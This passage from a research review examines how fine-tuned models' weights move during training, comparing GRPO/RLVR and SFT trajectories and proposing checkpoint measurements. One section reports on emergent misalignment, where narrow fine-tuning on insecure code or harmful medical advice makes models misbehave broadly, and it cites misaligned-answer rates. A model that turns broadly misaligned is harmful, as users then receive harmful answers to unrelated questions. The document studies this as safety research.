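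Qi and colleagues list two models trained with GRPO from the same 1.5-billion-weight checkpoint. The one from Liu and colleagues' project appears to have moved five times as far as the other, DeepScaleR, but nobody seems to have published measurements of the path it took.

### Abrupt turns in narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues, who produced the fine-tuned models that Nadaf studied, reported that a rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct changed direction abruptly during such training, at about the time the broad misbehaviour appeared. They compared the direction of the adapter's output vector, B, shortly before and shortly after each step.

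B starts at zero, so its direction is also the direction of its displacement from its starting point. On a straight path that direction would never change, so a large rotation is evidence of a bend. But the rotation looks more sudden when B is short. If B has length 0.1 and starts moving sideways by 0.01 per step, its direction turns by 45° in 10 steps. If it has length 1, the same turn takes 100 steps.

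Behaviour can change suddenly without any turn in the path through weight space. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer rise at a constant rate from −10 to 10 over 400 steps. The probability of that answer goes from 12% to 88% in only 80 steps, in the middle of the run.

Nadaf found something similar with a fixed direction in the model's activations. An ordinary model gave misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time as more of that direction was added. The experiment changed activations instead of weights, but it shows that behaviour can change very little at first and then quickly along a straight line.

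Small turns can also have large effects. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) rotated trained adapters in 18 models without changing the adapters' size. On four personality-like traits, turning an adapter 44° towards a random direction halved its effect. Turning it towards another trait's adapter halved the effect after only 26°, although 90% of its component along the original direction remained. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the direction of the turn as well as its angle.

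Reinforcement learning may make adapters turn more in general. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the set of output directions an adapter can use. In its theory, answers to a prompt share a component that keeps pulling updates in similar directions. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, removes much of this component, so the adapter's directions change more between checkpoints at the same learning rate.

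That seems to conflict with the idea that RLVR has a steadier direction than SFT. However, the comparison holds the learning rate fixed, while real RLVR runs use much lower rates and change the weights much less. Some of the extra turning could also be noise that cancels over longer stretches.

Model size affects whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell as the rank increased. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, it stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Each rank had only one run in this comparison, but the results suggest that a turn found in one model may not happen at other sizes.

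### The models and runs that researchers have measured

The table lists the main studies that measured the path of a fine-tuned language or robot model, or the angles between its stages.

| Source | Largest model | Longest run | Training | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RLVR | 32B | 1,200 steps, at 1.5B | Mathematics, instruction following | Lines fitted to each weight |
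| Wang and colleagues, SFT | 1.5B | One run | Grade-school mathematics | Lines fitted to each weight |
| Chen and colleagues | 14B | 150 steps | RLVR on mathematics | Prediction of later checkpoints |
| *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* | 8B | 500 steps | RLVR on mathematics | Main direction, prediction from early steps |
| *PRISM* | Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H | 960 steps | Reinforcement learning | Distance from the start |
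| Hoy and colleagues | 4B | 500 steps | Evolution strategies, GRPO | Growth of the displacement |
| Yadav and colleagues | π0 | Four learning rates | Robot demonstrations | Cosines between neighbouring updates |
| *ACLArena* | 8B | Four stages | Mathematics, search, shop, instructions | Angles between stages |
| Qi and colleagues | 8B | Up to three stages | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Angles between stages |

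None of these results shows that making a model larger makes its path less straight. Model size made no clear difference to the R² values that Wang and colleagues found for RLVR, but those values show only that large models also move persistently, not that their paths are straight.

The remaining problem is missing data. The table has no model above 32 billion weights and no continuous run longer than 1,200 steps. For tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns, it has data only from the ends of training stages. The evidence on SFT comes from one small language model, trained at an unusually high learning rate, and one robot policy. Wu and colleagues also say their merging results need testing on models with 14 and 70 billion weights.

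Theory gives no firm prediction for larger models. Malladi and colleagues' results suggest that the outputs of very wide networks change more nearly in proportion to changes in their weights, but the weights could still follow a curved path.

The released Olmo 3 checkpoints are the best place to start. The 7-billion-weight Think model has enough of them to compare the early and late parts of the RLVR stage, and the checkpoints at the end of each stage would give the missing angle between the weight changes in DPO and RLVR. Repeating this with the 32-billion-weight version would test the effect of size while keeping the training recipe similar. For larger models, a lab would need to release at least the start, middle and end of each stage, preferably in 32-bit precision so that rounding doesn't hide small movements.

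A lab that won't release weights could still publish the dot products between the displacements at its checkpoints. For 20 checkpoints, that is only 210 numbers. Readers could use them to calculate the lengths, the angles between different parts of the run, the principal components and the pooled R², and compare them with those of a random walk.
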